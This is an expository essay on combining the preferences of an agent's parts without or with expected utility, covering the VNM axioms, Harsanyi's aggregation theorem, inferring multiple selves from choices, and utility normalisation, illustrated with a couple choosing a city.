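# Combining the Preferences of an Agent's Parts Without Expected Utility

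## Agents with parts and the axioms of expected utility

Many agents don't fit decision theory's usual picture of a single chooser with one set of preferences. A person has drives that pull in different directions, a couple consists of two people, someone unsure about ethics may half believe two moral theories, and a neural network may contain tendencies that favour different behaviour. The theory of combining preferences studies how the whole should choose, given the preferences of its parts. The standard rule in economics assigns a numerical weight to each part's preferences and maximises the expected value of the weighted sum. Most alternative rules come from rejecting one of the assumptions that lead to the standard one.

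Someone who would rather have €10 today than €12 in two weeks may still prefer €12 in three weeks to €10 in one week, although the extra money and the extra wait are the same in both cases. *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* reports that many psychological and economic studies have found this pattern, and that researchers often explain it by two systems in the person, one impulsive and one concerned with self-control. If they are right, one part wants money now and the other wants the larger sum, but the person can take only one of the offers. Knowing exactly what each part wants is not enough to settle which offer to take.

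### What counts as a part

Mathematically, a part is anything with preferences over the options, including the risky ones. It is harder to say whether something in the world fits this definition. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit says he has no satisfactory criterion and uses a practical test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which treats a thing as an agent if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict what it does. A corporation and the people in it all pass this test, so the corporation is an agent composed of agents. A random crowd contains agents but is probably not one itself. A composite agent need not be more powerful than its parts. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency, though much less than its members.

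In *Coalitional Agency*, Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, goes further and treats an agent's goals as parts that look after their own interests and understand their situation. Ngo extends the idea to a person's past selves and to the states that formed the United States, but concedes that the assumption becomes less plausible for smaller parts. A broad worldview might protect itself against rivals, but it is much harder to believe that a single habit would.

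The claim that an agent behaves as if it had certain parts is weaker than the claim that those parts exist as separate mechanisms inside it. In the case of the impatient person, the stronger claim is still disputed. *Arbitration between Controlled and Impulsive Choices* recounts some brain-imaging experiments that found different neural systems active in choices driven by immediate and by delayed rewards, but other work points to a single system that represents both kinds of reward. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting*, a study of how brain regions work together, found that people's impatience correlated both with connections inside the single system and with that system's connections to the two supposedly rival systems, so its results do not settle which account is right.

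In language models, researchers can intervene on the mechanism directly. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chat models with models trained to reason at length before answering, using 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shifted between perspectives about 21 percentage points more often than that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same base, after the researchers adjusted for length. In a smaller model distilled from R1, they strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, and accuracy rose. This is evidence of a working mechanism for internal debate, but weaker evidence of parts in the sense needed here, because reasoning can include an objection to a step in a chemistry problem without any part of the model having a preference about how the world turns out.

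A good fit to behaviour cannot establish the stronger claim, because different sets of parts can produce the same behaviour. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes it favours. It combines parts by raising each part's distribution to the power of that part's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, two equally weighted parts with the distributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/5, 2/5, 2/5) combine into a whole that gives three outcomes equal probability. Two equally weighted parts with the distributions (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (2/5, 1/5, 2/5) produce the same whole.

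How much it matters whether the parts really exist depends on the rule for combining their preferences. A weighted sum uses only the parts' preferences, which a useful description of the agent can supply. But a procedure that discourages the parts from lying is useful only if there are parts that can lie.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too, with probability 1 on one entry. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities:

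EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* calculates expected utility for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry without one has utility 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the person should take the umbrella.

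### The four axioms and the theorem

The best-known argument for ranking lotteries by expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived it from four conditions on preferences, now known as the VNM axioms. In the list below, L, M and N are any lotteries, and "at least as good" refers to the agent's own preferences.

- Completeness: either L is at least as good as M, or M is at least as good as L, or both. Someone weighing a career in the army against one in the priesthood must prefer one of them or find them equally good.
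- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water prefers tea to water.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. A cook who likes a large omelette better than a small one, and a small one better than a ruined one, will at some probability of success find the gamble on an extra, possibly rotten egg exactly as good as the small omelette.
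- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if a lottery giving L with probability p and N otherwise is at least as good as one giving M with probability p and N otherwise, for every p above zero. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".

The theorem is that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility function such that L is at least as good as M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high. With finitely many outcomes, the proof uses completeness and transitivity to order them from worst to best, then assigns utility 0 to the worst and 1 to the best. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the probability of the best outcome in that gamble becomes that outcome's utility. By independence, replacing every outcome in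 a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The overall chance of the best outcome is then the original lottery's expected utility. For instance, if a middling outcome has utility 0.5, a lottery with a 0.6 chance of it and a 0.4 chance of the best outcome reduces to a 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 chance of the best. Since a higher chance of the best outcome is better, a lottery with higher expected utility is better.

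*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) contains the proof written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. The theorem therefore follows from the axioms, and any disagreement has to be about them.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether treating the completeness axiom as valid was appropriate, and that the game theorist Robert Aumann found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Someone choosing between the army and the priesthood, for example, may prefer neither. If they considered the two careers equally good, a slightly higher army salary would make them prefer the army. Often it does not, and then the person has no ranking of the two at all. Philosophers and economists call such preferences incomplete.

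Defenders of the axioms find each one plausible in itself, or argue that agents who break them do badly over a series of choices, for example by accepting trades that together lose them money (a "money pump"). *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), a companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Hammond that agents who do not maximise expected utility will over time be either inconsistent or not guided purely by consequences. Critics can answer that their preferred rule escapes the argument, or that it is acceptable not to be guided purely by consequences.

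The discussion so far concerns one agent with one set of preferences. An agent with parts may violate the four axioms even if every part satisfies them. Suppose the whole prefers one option to another only when every part does. If two parts disagree about a pair of options, the whole has no ranking of that pair, which violates completeness. Majority voting can settle such disagreements, but it can violate transitivity. If three parts rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. Giving one part absolute priority and using the others only to break ties violates continuity, because no gain to the others could make up for even a tiny risk to the favoured part.

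Independence might fail for a different reason. The expected utility of a mixture always lies between the expected utilities of the things mixed, so a VNM agent never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. An agent with two parts that each want their own way might prefer the toss, because it gives each part a chance.

One can require the whole agent, as well as its parts, to satisfy the axioms. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that such an agent must maximise a weighted sum of its parts' utilities if it respects the preferences they all share.

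### Zero and unit

Preferences do not determine a unique utility function. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the agent's ranking of lotteries unchanged. In the umbrella example, doubling the utilities and adding 3 turns the comparison of 5 with 4 into one of 13 with 11, and the walker still takes the umbrella. The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

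The relative spacing of the utilities is not arbitrary, because changing it can change the advice. If the wet walk has utility 2, the encumbered walk 4 and the free walk 8, the outcomes are in the same order as before. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The advice reverses because the new utilities describe a walker with different preferences about risk.

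The freedom to choose a utility scale's zero and unit is harmless for one agent, but it is a serious obstacle to adding the utilities of two agents, because each scale has its own zero and unit. Suppose one part of a person gives an evening out utility 1 and an evening at home 0, and another part gives the reverse. The two options tie when the utilities are added. If we multiply the second part's numbers by ten, which doesn't change its preferences, staying at home wins by 10 to 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility puts it, Alice's 10 is no more equivalent to Bob's 10 than an A in differential equations is to an A in basket weaving.

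Whether the two scales can be compared depends partly on what utility is. The companion entry distinguishes realists from formalists. Realists hold that utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, so they can hope to find out which of two parts wants something more. Formalists hold that utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences. On their view there is no such fact to find, and whoever combines the parts has to choose a common scale and defend the choice on other grounds.

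### Feasible results and the Pareto frontier

Some options can be compared without putting the parts' utilities on a common scale. Every option open to the whole agent, including lotteries, gives each part an expected utility. The feasible set is the set of all lists of these utilities, with one number per part. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible lists in which no part can gain unless another loses.

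Lotteries can change which options lie on the frontier. Say two parts get (4, 1) from one option, (1, 4) from a second and (2, 2) from a third. Neither of the first two is better than the third for both parts. But a fair coin toss between the first two gives each part an expected 2.5, so the third option is no longer on the frontier if the agent can toss coins.

Changing the zero or unit of a part's utility scale moves the points but doesn't change which options are on the frontier, because the definition compares a part's utility only with that same part's utility under other options. For the same reason, the frontier is little help when the parts conflict. Both (4, 1) and (1, 4) lie on it, and choosing between them requires deciding how much one part's loss should count against the other's gain.

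### A couple choosing a city

Scott Garrabrant describes a test case in *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational*. Alice and Bob, a married couple, are deciding where to buy a house and live for the rest of their lives. The couple is the agent, and the two spouses are its parts. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would move to Boston if those were the only options. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which would be far better for him than either other city and about as good as Boston for Alice. They think the chance of an offer is 80 percent and want to decide now what they will do in either case.

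Garrabrant's couple will go to California if the offer comes, but they have to decide where to go if it does not. They choose Atlanta, which violates the independence axiom. Garrabrant thinks a single person could reasonably treat different kinds of preferences as the couple does.

Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the following numbers are illustrative, chosen to match the story. They assume a common scale, which the VNM theorem does not provide.

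| | Atlanta | Boston | California (open with probability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Different rules for combining Alice's and Bob's preferences part with different axioms.

| Rule for the whole | VNM axiom given up |
|---|---|
| Maximise a weighted sum of the parts' utilities | None |
| Maximise the product of the parts' gains over what they get without an agreement (Nash bargaining) | Independence |
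| Maximise the geometric average of the parts' expected utilities | Independence |
| Prefer an option only when every part does | Completeness |
| Value each lottery as the most cautious part does | Independence |
| Merge the parts' differing probabilities into one distribution, then maximise a weighted sum | None, though the whole may overrule a preference that all parts share |
| Let the parts vote, or use another procedure that they cannot profitably game | Depends on the procedure; majority voting can violate transitivity |

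## Identifying the parts of an agent from its choices

Combining the preferences of an agent's parts requires knowing how many parts there are and what each one wants. An observer can't question a person's drives separately, as they could the two members of a couple, and often the only evidence is what the whole person chooses. Economists, who usually call the parts "selves" or "rationales", have studied how much an observer can infer from such evidence since the 1950s, and many of their results are discouraging.

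### Choosing in a circle

An agent with one transitive ranking never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but people sometimes choose this way. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, Kenneth May (1954) examined circular choices among three options that differed in three attributes. He concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately, and he attributed the circular choices to people using several criteria at once.

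For example, someone might compare flats on rent, commute and size, and prefer whichever flat is better on at least two of the three. Flat A has the lowest rent, then B, then C. Flat B has the shortest commute, then C, then A. Flat C is the largest, then A, then B. This person prefers A to B (on rent and size), B to C (on rent and commute) and C to A (on commute and size). Each attribute acts as a part with its own transitive ranking, and the cycle arises in the same way as the one among three voters.

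One circle is weak evidence of such parts. Someone who tossed a fair coin for each of the three pairs would choose in a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Repeated choices help to distinguish circular preferences from noise. In the experiment behind *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, and four models with transitive preferences all did better than four models that allowed circles. But *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) cites another experiment that allowed for random error and still found evidence against transitive preferences.

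Even a stable circle does little to identify the parts behind it. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that simple majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, so an observer who is free to add parts can explain any such pattern as a majority vote. His proof adds two voters for each pair in which the pattern puts x above y. One ranks x first, y second and the remaining options in some order. The other ranks the remaining options in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, and their votes cancel out on every other pair. For the three flats, this method yields six parts, although three attributes were enough.

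Majority voting does rule out direct reversals, because a majority cannot prefer x to y and also y to x. Aguiar and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys three bundles of goods at three different sets of prices. Each time, the chosen bundle costs 22 and the other two would have cost 13 and 25, so the shopper turned down the cheaper one and could not afford the more expensive one. The three rejections form a cycle, but no two purchases contradict each other directly. According to Aguiar and colleagues, violations of full consistency are common in both field and laboratory data, while direct reversals are not. This pattern fits parts that vote, but it also fits a shopper who is undecided or who judges the bundles imprecisely.

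### Parts that take turns

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) assume that each part ranks all the options and that one part alone chooses from each menu (a set of available options). They borrow the example of a diner who orders chicken when the menu consists of steak and chicken, but steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. The diner may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook a good steak. No single ranking fits these choices, because someone with one ranking who picks steak from the longer menu would also pick it from the shorter one. Economists call this requirement "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It concerns menus, unlike the VNM independence axiom, which concerns lotteries. Two rankings do fit the choices, one with steak on top when frog's legs are available and one with chicken on top when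 they are not.

If there are N options, turn-taking among N parts can explain any pattern of choices, provided each part ranks a different option first, because whatever the agent picks will be some part's favourite. Kalai and colleagues lower the number to N − 1. Their proof takes an option b that the agent does not pick from the full menu and, for every other option, includes a ranking with that option first and b second. If the agent picks something other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If the agent picks b, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by the missing option explains the choice, because b is the highest-ranked option available.

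In the diner's case, chicken can serve as b. One part then ranks the dishes steak, chicken, frog's legs, and the other ranks them in reverse. Together the two rankings explain the diner's choice of steak from the full menu. They can also explain any of the eight possible combinations of choices from the three pairs of dishes, so no choice from a two-dish menu could refute the theory that two parts take turns.

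As the number of options, N, grows, the share of complete choice patterns that can be explained by fewer than the maximum of N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. Kalai and colleagues propose judging an explanation by the smallest number of rankings that can account for the choices. By that standard, a two-part account of choices among twenty options is informative, while a nineteen-part account is worthless because nineteen parts can fit any pattern of choices.

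The smallest number of rankings that fits an agent's choices can still be misleading. Suppose a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the guest's parts take turns choosing, reproducing this habit with N slices takes log₂N rankings, rounded up, or three for eight slices and ten for a thousand. An observer who knows that the guest worries about looking greedy needs only one ranking, which takes both cake and appearances into account. Finding the smallest number is also difficult in practice. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) cites proofs that fitting several rankings to choices is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

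*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) considers rules that combine the preferences of all an agent's parts, or selves, in every choice. It shows that even a researcher who has specified exactly how these preferences combine usually gets no testable prediction without also limiting the number of selves. The model can explain more choice patterns as the number of selves rises, and with enough selves it can explain all of them. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are.

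### A bargain between two selves

Some rules restrict an agent's choices however many selves it has. One is fallback bargaining, which de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) use in *Reason-based choice* to explain two well-documented habits of shoppers. Suppose two flats cost the same, but A has better schools nearby and B is closer to work. In typical experiments, about half the subjects choose each option. In the compromise effect, the experimenter adds a flat C that is even closer to work than B but has worse schools, and most people choose B, which is now the middle option. In the attraction effect, C is instead worse than B on both counts but still closer to work than A, and most people again choose B.

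In the model, one self ranks the flats by commute and the other by schools. Each self gives a flat one point for every available flat it ranks below that one. Each flat then has two scores, and the person picks the flat whose lower score is highest.

| Available flats | A's scores (commute, schools) | B's scores | C's scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | – | A and B tie |
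| A, B, and a C closer to work than B but with the worst schools | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | B |
| A, B, and a C worse than B on both counts but closer to work than A | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | B |

Adding the two scores would not produce the compromise effect, because all three flats would have 2 points. It would still produce the attraction effect, with totals of 2, 3 and 1.

De Clippel and Eliaz cite a 1989 study in which the same group of subjects showed both effects to about the same degree, as one would expect if the effects have a common cause. But an even split between A and B in a group does not imply that each person's two selves are tied, because half the group might firmly prefer A and the other half B.

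Fallback bargaining makes testable predictions. As in models where the whole ranks two options only if its parts agree, one option beats another outright only when both selves prefer it. If both selves prefer A to B and B to C, then both prefer A to C, so the agent cannot choose in a circle. The same holds for any number of selves, so May's circles, which majority voting explains with three parts, would refute fallback bargaining regardless of how many selves it assumes. For the two-self version, de Clippel and Eliaz list eight conditions that an agent's choices satisfy exactly when the model fits them. One condition is that an agent torn over every pair among three options must pick a single winner from all three.

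If the conditions hold, the choices almost determine the two rankings. Suppose one self ranks four options a, b, c, d, and the other ranks them b, a, d, c. If the selves swap their views about a and b only, the rankings become b, a, c, d and a, b, d, c. Every choice stays the same, because both selves prefer a and b to c and d, and their disagreement over c and d matters only when a and b are both unavailable. The observer can tell that the selves disagree within each pair, but not whether the self that prefers a to b also prefers c to d.

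The method also recovers only the order of each self's preferences, not their strength. Suppose one option is worth 100 to the first self and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 100, and a third is worth 2 to each. Fallback bargaining selects the third, just as it would if that option were worth 50 to each. De Clippel and Eliaz suspect that real people might not choose the third option when it is worth only 2 to each self, and they suggest scores that reflect how much each self prefers one option to another. Such scores require numerical utilities, which choices among sure options do not provide.

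### What to settle before fitting a model

The number of parts an agent appears to have depends on the rule an observer assumes. For example, a voter might line up the candidates from left to right and always pick the one in the middle. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the parts take turns choosing, reproducing this behaviour with N candidates takes more than N − 6√N rankings, or over 9,400 for 10,000 candidates. Under fallback bargaining, it takes only two parts, one that prefers candidates further to the left and one that prefers candidates further to the right. The middle candidate wins because the lower of its two scores is higher than any other candidate's lower score. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that two opposed rationales may be the better explanation.

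Conversely, the same two selves can choose differently under different rules. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi analyse a rule that compares the two selves' favourites and picks the one the other self ranks higher. With the flats, this rule produces the attraction effect by picking B, which the schools self ranks second, over A, which the commute self ranks last. But when C is closest to work and B is in the middle, B is neither self's favourite, so the rule produces a tie between A and C. Most people choose the middle option in the compromise experiments, which is evidence for fallback bargaining over this rule.

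Fixing the number of parts does not make a model testable if the rule for combining them is unrestricted, because the rule could simply list what the agent chose from each menu. Even a model with one part would then fit. If the number of parts is fixed and the rule must come from a restricted family, the agent's choices can contradict the model. Suppose the model has two parts that take turns choosing, and the observer can assign each choice to either part. The agent picks x from a menu of x, y and z, switches to y when a fourth option is added, and switches to z when a fifth is added. All three menus contain x, y and z, so a single ranking can explain at most one of these choices, and two parts cannot explain all three.

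An observer should therefore choose the number of parts and the kind of rule before fitting them to the data, and should be able to name choices that would refute the combination. If both are left open, the model can fit any choices. Fixing the rule alone is enough for fallback bargaining, but Ambrus and Rozen's result suggests that it is unlikely to be enough in general. Theories of risk that give each person one optimistic and one pessimistic self at least fix the number of parts in advance.

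### Evidence other than the agent's choices

When the agent is a household, an observer can count its parts, because they are people. De Clippel and Eliaz cite work by the economist Pierre-André Chiappori on when a couple's hours of paid work are enough to recover both partners' preferences and the way they reach decisions. The observer can also question the partners separately and compare their answers with what was inferred from their hours.

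For a single person, information about motives can reduce the number of parts needed to explain the choices, as it does for the guest who avoids the largest slice of cake. Choices between menus can be a reason to add a part. An agent with a single fixed ranking never gains from a shorter menu, so a person who pays to have the cigarettes removed from the house may have one part that is guarding against another. Economists have built models in which one self selects the menu and another later chooses from it. Brain imaging, or direct intervention on a language model, might also settle questions about an agent's parts that behaviour leaves open.

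According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Ngo would count a component as a subagent only if it understands its situation. One could test for this by changing a part's prospects while keeping the options the same. A faction in a political party may start to bargain harder today if it learns that it will lose its vote next month. Commuting time, which served as a part in the choice of a flat, cannot respond to such news.

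## Adding the parts' utilities with weights

The main argument for maximising a weighted sum of the parts' utilities is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Harsanyi was thinking of a society and its members, but the mathematics applies to any whole with parts. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, suggests applying it to the European Union acting for its member states, to a person unsure which moral theory is right, and to an AI system acting for a group of people.

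### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each part's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The whole's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every part finds two lotteries equally good, so does the whole. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

Take any VNM utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the parts and u for the whole. Then there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery L,

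u(L) = w₁u₁(L) + w₂u₂(L) + … + wₙuₙ(L) + c

The constant makes no difference to any choice, so the whole ranks lotteries by a weighted sum.

Pareto indifference alone does not guarantee that the weights are positive. Alice and Bob, the couple choosing a city, get utilities of 2 and 1 from Atlanta, 1 and 3 from Boston, and 1 and 10 from California. Suppose the couple ranked Boston first and the other two cities tied for last. That ranking satisfies Pareto indifference, with a weight of −9/7 on Alice and −1/7 on Bob, even though California is as good as Boston for Alice and much better for Bob. Hänni rules out negative weights by assuming that the whole finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every part does. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) also assumes that the whole prefers a lottery that is better for some part and worse for none. All the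 weights are then positive and unique, provided that for each part there are two lotteries that every other part finds equally good but this part does not. Two drives that always have the same preferences fail this condition, and their weights are not unique, because shifting weight from one to the other does not change the whole's preferences.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, her friend likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Consider two ways of handing out fruit by tossing a fair coin:

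| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched toss | Ann gets an apple, her friend a strawberry | Both get a coconut |
| Opposed toss | Ann gets an apple, her friend a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, her friend a strawberry |

Under either toss Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and her friend has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each of them finds the two tosses equally good, so the whole must as well. Since the whole maximises expected utility,

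½u(apple, strawberry) + ½u(coconut, coconut) = ½u(apple, coconut) + ½u(coconut, strawberry)

If we set the utility of two coconuts to zero and double both sides, the value of pleasing both people equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing her friend alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the whole must rank lotteries as she does, so its utility is hers multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

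Hänni gives a short proof for any number of parts and any finite number of outcomes. The proof treats each utility function as a vector with one number per outcome. If the whole's vector were not a weighted sum of the parts' vectors plus a constant, some small shift of probability between outcomes would change the whole's expected utility but leave every part's unchanged, which would violate Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's own proof relied on extra assumptions, which *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* describes as unnecessary.

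The fruit example also shows that someone who rejects the conclusion must reject Pareto indifference. The two people always fare equally well under the matched toss, whereas the opposed toss always disappoints one of them. A whole that cared about equality between its parts might therefore prefer the matched toss, which would violate Pareto indifference. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, some critics accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but not for uncertain ones.

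Hänni has a different doubt, which applies especially to the human mind. A whole might have preferences that it does not hold on behalf of any part. For example, if a person values being consistent and none of their drives does, the person may prefer one lottery to another even when every drive is indifferent between them.

### Weights from the Pareto frontier

A second argument for weighted sums requires only that the whole chooses a point on the Pareto frontier, that it can use lotteries, and that the parts agree on the probabilities. The whole does not have to satisfy the VNM axioms.

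With two parts, each option can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one part's expected utility on each axis. Because lotteries are available, the feasible set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so its edge has no dents. For a given pair of weights, the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Sliding that line outwards until it is about to leave the feasible set gives the options with the highest sum. Conversely, because the set has no dents, every point on its frontier has a straight line that touches the set there without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives weights for which the point has the highest sum, though at the ends of the frontier one weight may have to be zero. With more parts, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

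For Alice and Bob, the frontier is the straight line from Atlanta to California. If they move from California to Atlanta, Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 9, so the two cities tie when Alice's weight is nine times Bob's. The couple should choose California if the ratio is lower and Atlanta if it is higher. If California is unavailable, the frontier runs from Atlanta to Boston, and these two tie when Alice's weight is twice Bob's.

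Because of these ratios, no weighted sum can reproduce the choices in Garrabrant's story. The couple would pick Boston over Atlanta if those were the only options, so Alice's weight must be less than twice Bob's. But they pick Atlanta over Boston as the backup in case California falls through, so her weight must also be more than twice Bob's.

The argument fails without lotteries. Suppose the whole must choose between three options that give its two parts utilities of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2). No weights select the third option, although it is on the frontier. The weighted sums of the first two options average 2.5 times the total weight, so at least one of them is higher than the third option's, which is 2 times the total weight.

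The frontier argument is also weaker than Harsanyi's theorem because it supplies weights only for a single choice from a single feasible set, and those weights might differ for the next choice. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a reason to keep them the same when each part's utilities from separate decisions add up. Suppose a person has an ambitious part and a sociable part. On weekdays, moving an hour from work to friends would lower the ambitious part's utility by 1 and raise the sociable part's by 3. At weekends, moving an hour from friends to work would lower the sociable part's utility by 1 and raise the ambitious part's by 1. Making both changes would leave the ambitious part's total unchanged and raise the sociable part's by 2. The person missed this improvement by giving the parts different relative weights on weekdays and at weekends. Treutlein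 proves that if the frontiers are smooth, a set of decisions leaves no such improvement available only if they all use the same weights.

### Why weights need a common scale

Neither argument determines the weights, and the weights have no meaning until someone chooses a scale for each part's utility. If the weights stay the same, rescaling one part's utilities can change which option has the highest weighted sum, so "equal weights" can mean different rules on different scales. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) calls the weights in Harsanyi's theorem "almost arbitrary" when the utility functions are not fixed.

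The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem concerns only one set of preferences at a time. If Bob's tastes changed, the theorem would allow the couple to switch to completely different weights. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this objection with a single rule for every possible combination of utility functions. He requires the whole's ranking of two options to depend only on the parts' utilities for those two. The same weights must then apply whatever the parts' utility functions are. Danan notes that the weights must also be equal if the rule ignores which part is which.

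However, Mongin's rule takes utility functions as input, so multiplying all of Alice's utilities by five is a change the rule should respond to. The result determines the weights only if we already know how Alice's units of utility compare with Bob's.

Sen also doubted that VNM utilities measure what the whole should add up, an argument that John Weymark later made precise. As Karni and Weymark explain, the square root of each lottery's expected utility would represent a part's preferences equally well, because the part would still prefer lotteries with higher numbers. If the square root measured how much Bob benefits, California would be worth about 3.2 to him and Boston about 1.7. The couple would still have to maximise a weighted sum of VNM utilities to satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, but that sum would no longer be a sum of benefits. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as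 a proof of utilitarianism, but a smaller one for somebody who only wants the whole to choose consistently and respect unanimity.

### The couple on three scales

One way to set the scales is to use the utilities as given, which makes sense if they already measure something comparable across parts, such as strength of desire. Another is range normalisation, which rescales each part's utilities so that its worst option has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. A third is variance normalisation, which divides each part's utilities by their standard deviation (how far they typically lie from their average) so that every part's utilities are equally spread out.

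On the range-normalised scale, Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 1, 0 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 2/9 and 1. If the three cities count equally, the standard deviations for variance normalisation are about 0.47 for Alice and 3.86 for Bob. The table gives the sums.

| Scale | Alice's weight relative to Bob's, in the original units | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
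| Original utilities | 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Range-normalised | 9 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Variance-normalised | about 8.2 | 4.50 | 2.90 | 4.71 |

With the original utilities, California clearly wins and Boston comes second. Both normalisations put Atlanta well ahead of Boston, because the large gap between Bob's best and worst options shrinks all his other preferences. Range normalisation ties Atlanta with California, since each city is one spouse's best option and the other's worst.

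If California is no longer available and the couple recalculate the range, Alice's utilities for Atlanta and Boston become 1 and 0, and Bob's become 0 and 1. Atlanta's lead of 1 to 0.22 becomes a tie, and variance normalisation also produces a tie. With only two options, each part's VNM utilities show which one it prefers but not how strongly.

### The case for range normalisation

Economists call the rule that adds range-normalised utilities "relative utilitarianism". Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from weakened versions of the conditions that Kenneth Arrow used to prove that no satisfactory voting rule exists. One of Arrow's conditions, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", requires that the whole's ranking of two options depend only on how the parts rank those two. The condition that the diner with the frog's legs violated has the same name, but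 it concerns changes in the menu, while Arrow's concerns changes in the parts' preferences.

Dhillon and Mertens argue that comparing strengths of preference requires giving up Arrow's condition, because the only evidence that one part prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x is how both parts compare x and y with other options. They therefore let the whole's preferences depend on the strength of the parts' preferences. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies their weakened conditions.

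On this view, California is relevant to the comparison of Atlanta with Boston even if the couple cannot go there. Bob would be indifferent between Boston and a lottery with a 2/9 chance of California and a 7/9 chance of Atlanta. This fact about his preferences shows that he cares less about the gap between Boston and Atlanta than about the gap between California and Boston.

Karni and Weymark reach the same rule more directly, by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. They measure how strongly a part prefers one lottery to another by the difference in its range-normalised utility. Their condition is that if two parts have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and every other part is indifferent, the whole must be indifferent. Harsanyi's theorem already gives a weighted sum, and the weights must be equal for every such pair of opposite preferences to cancel out.

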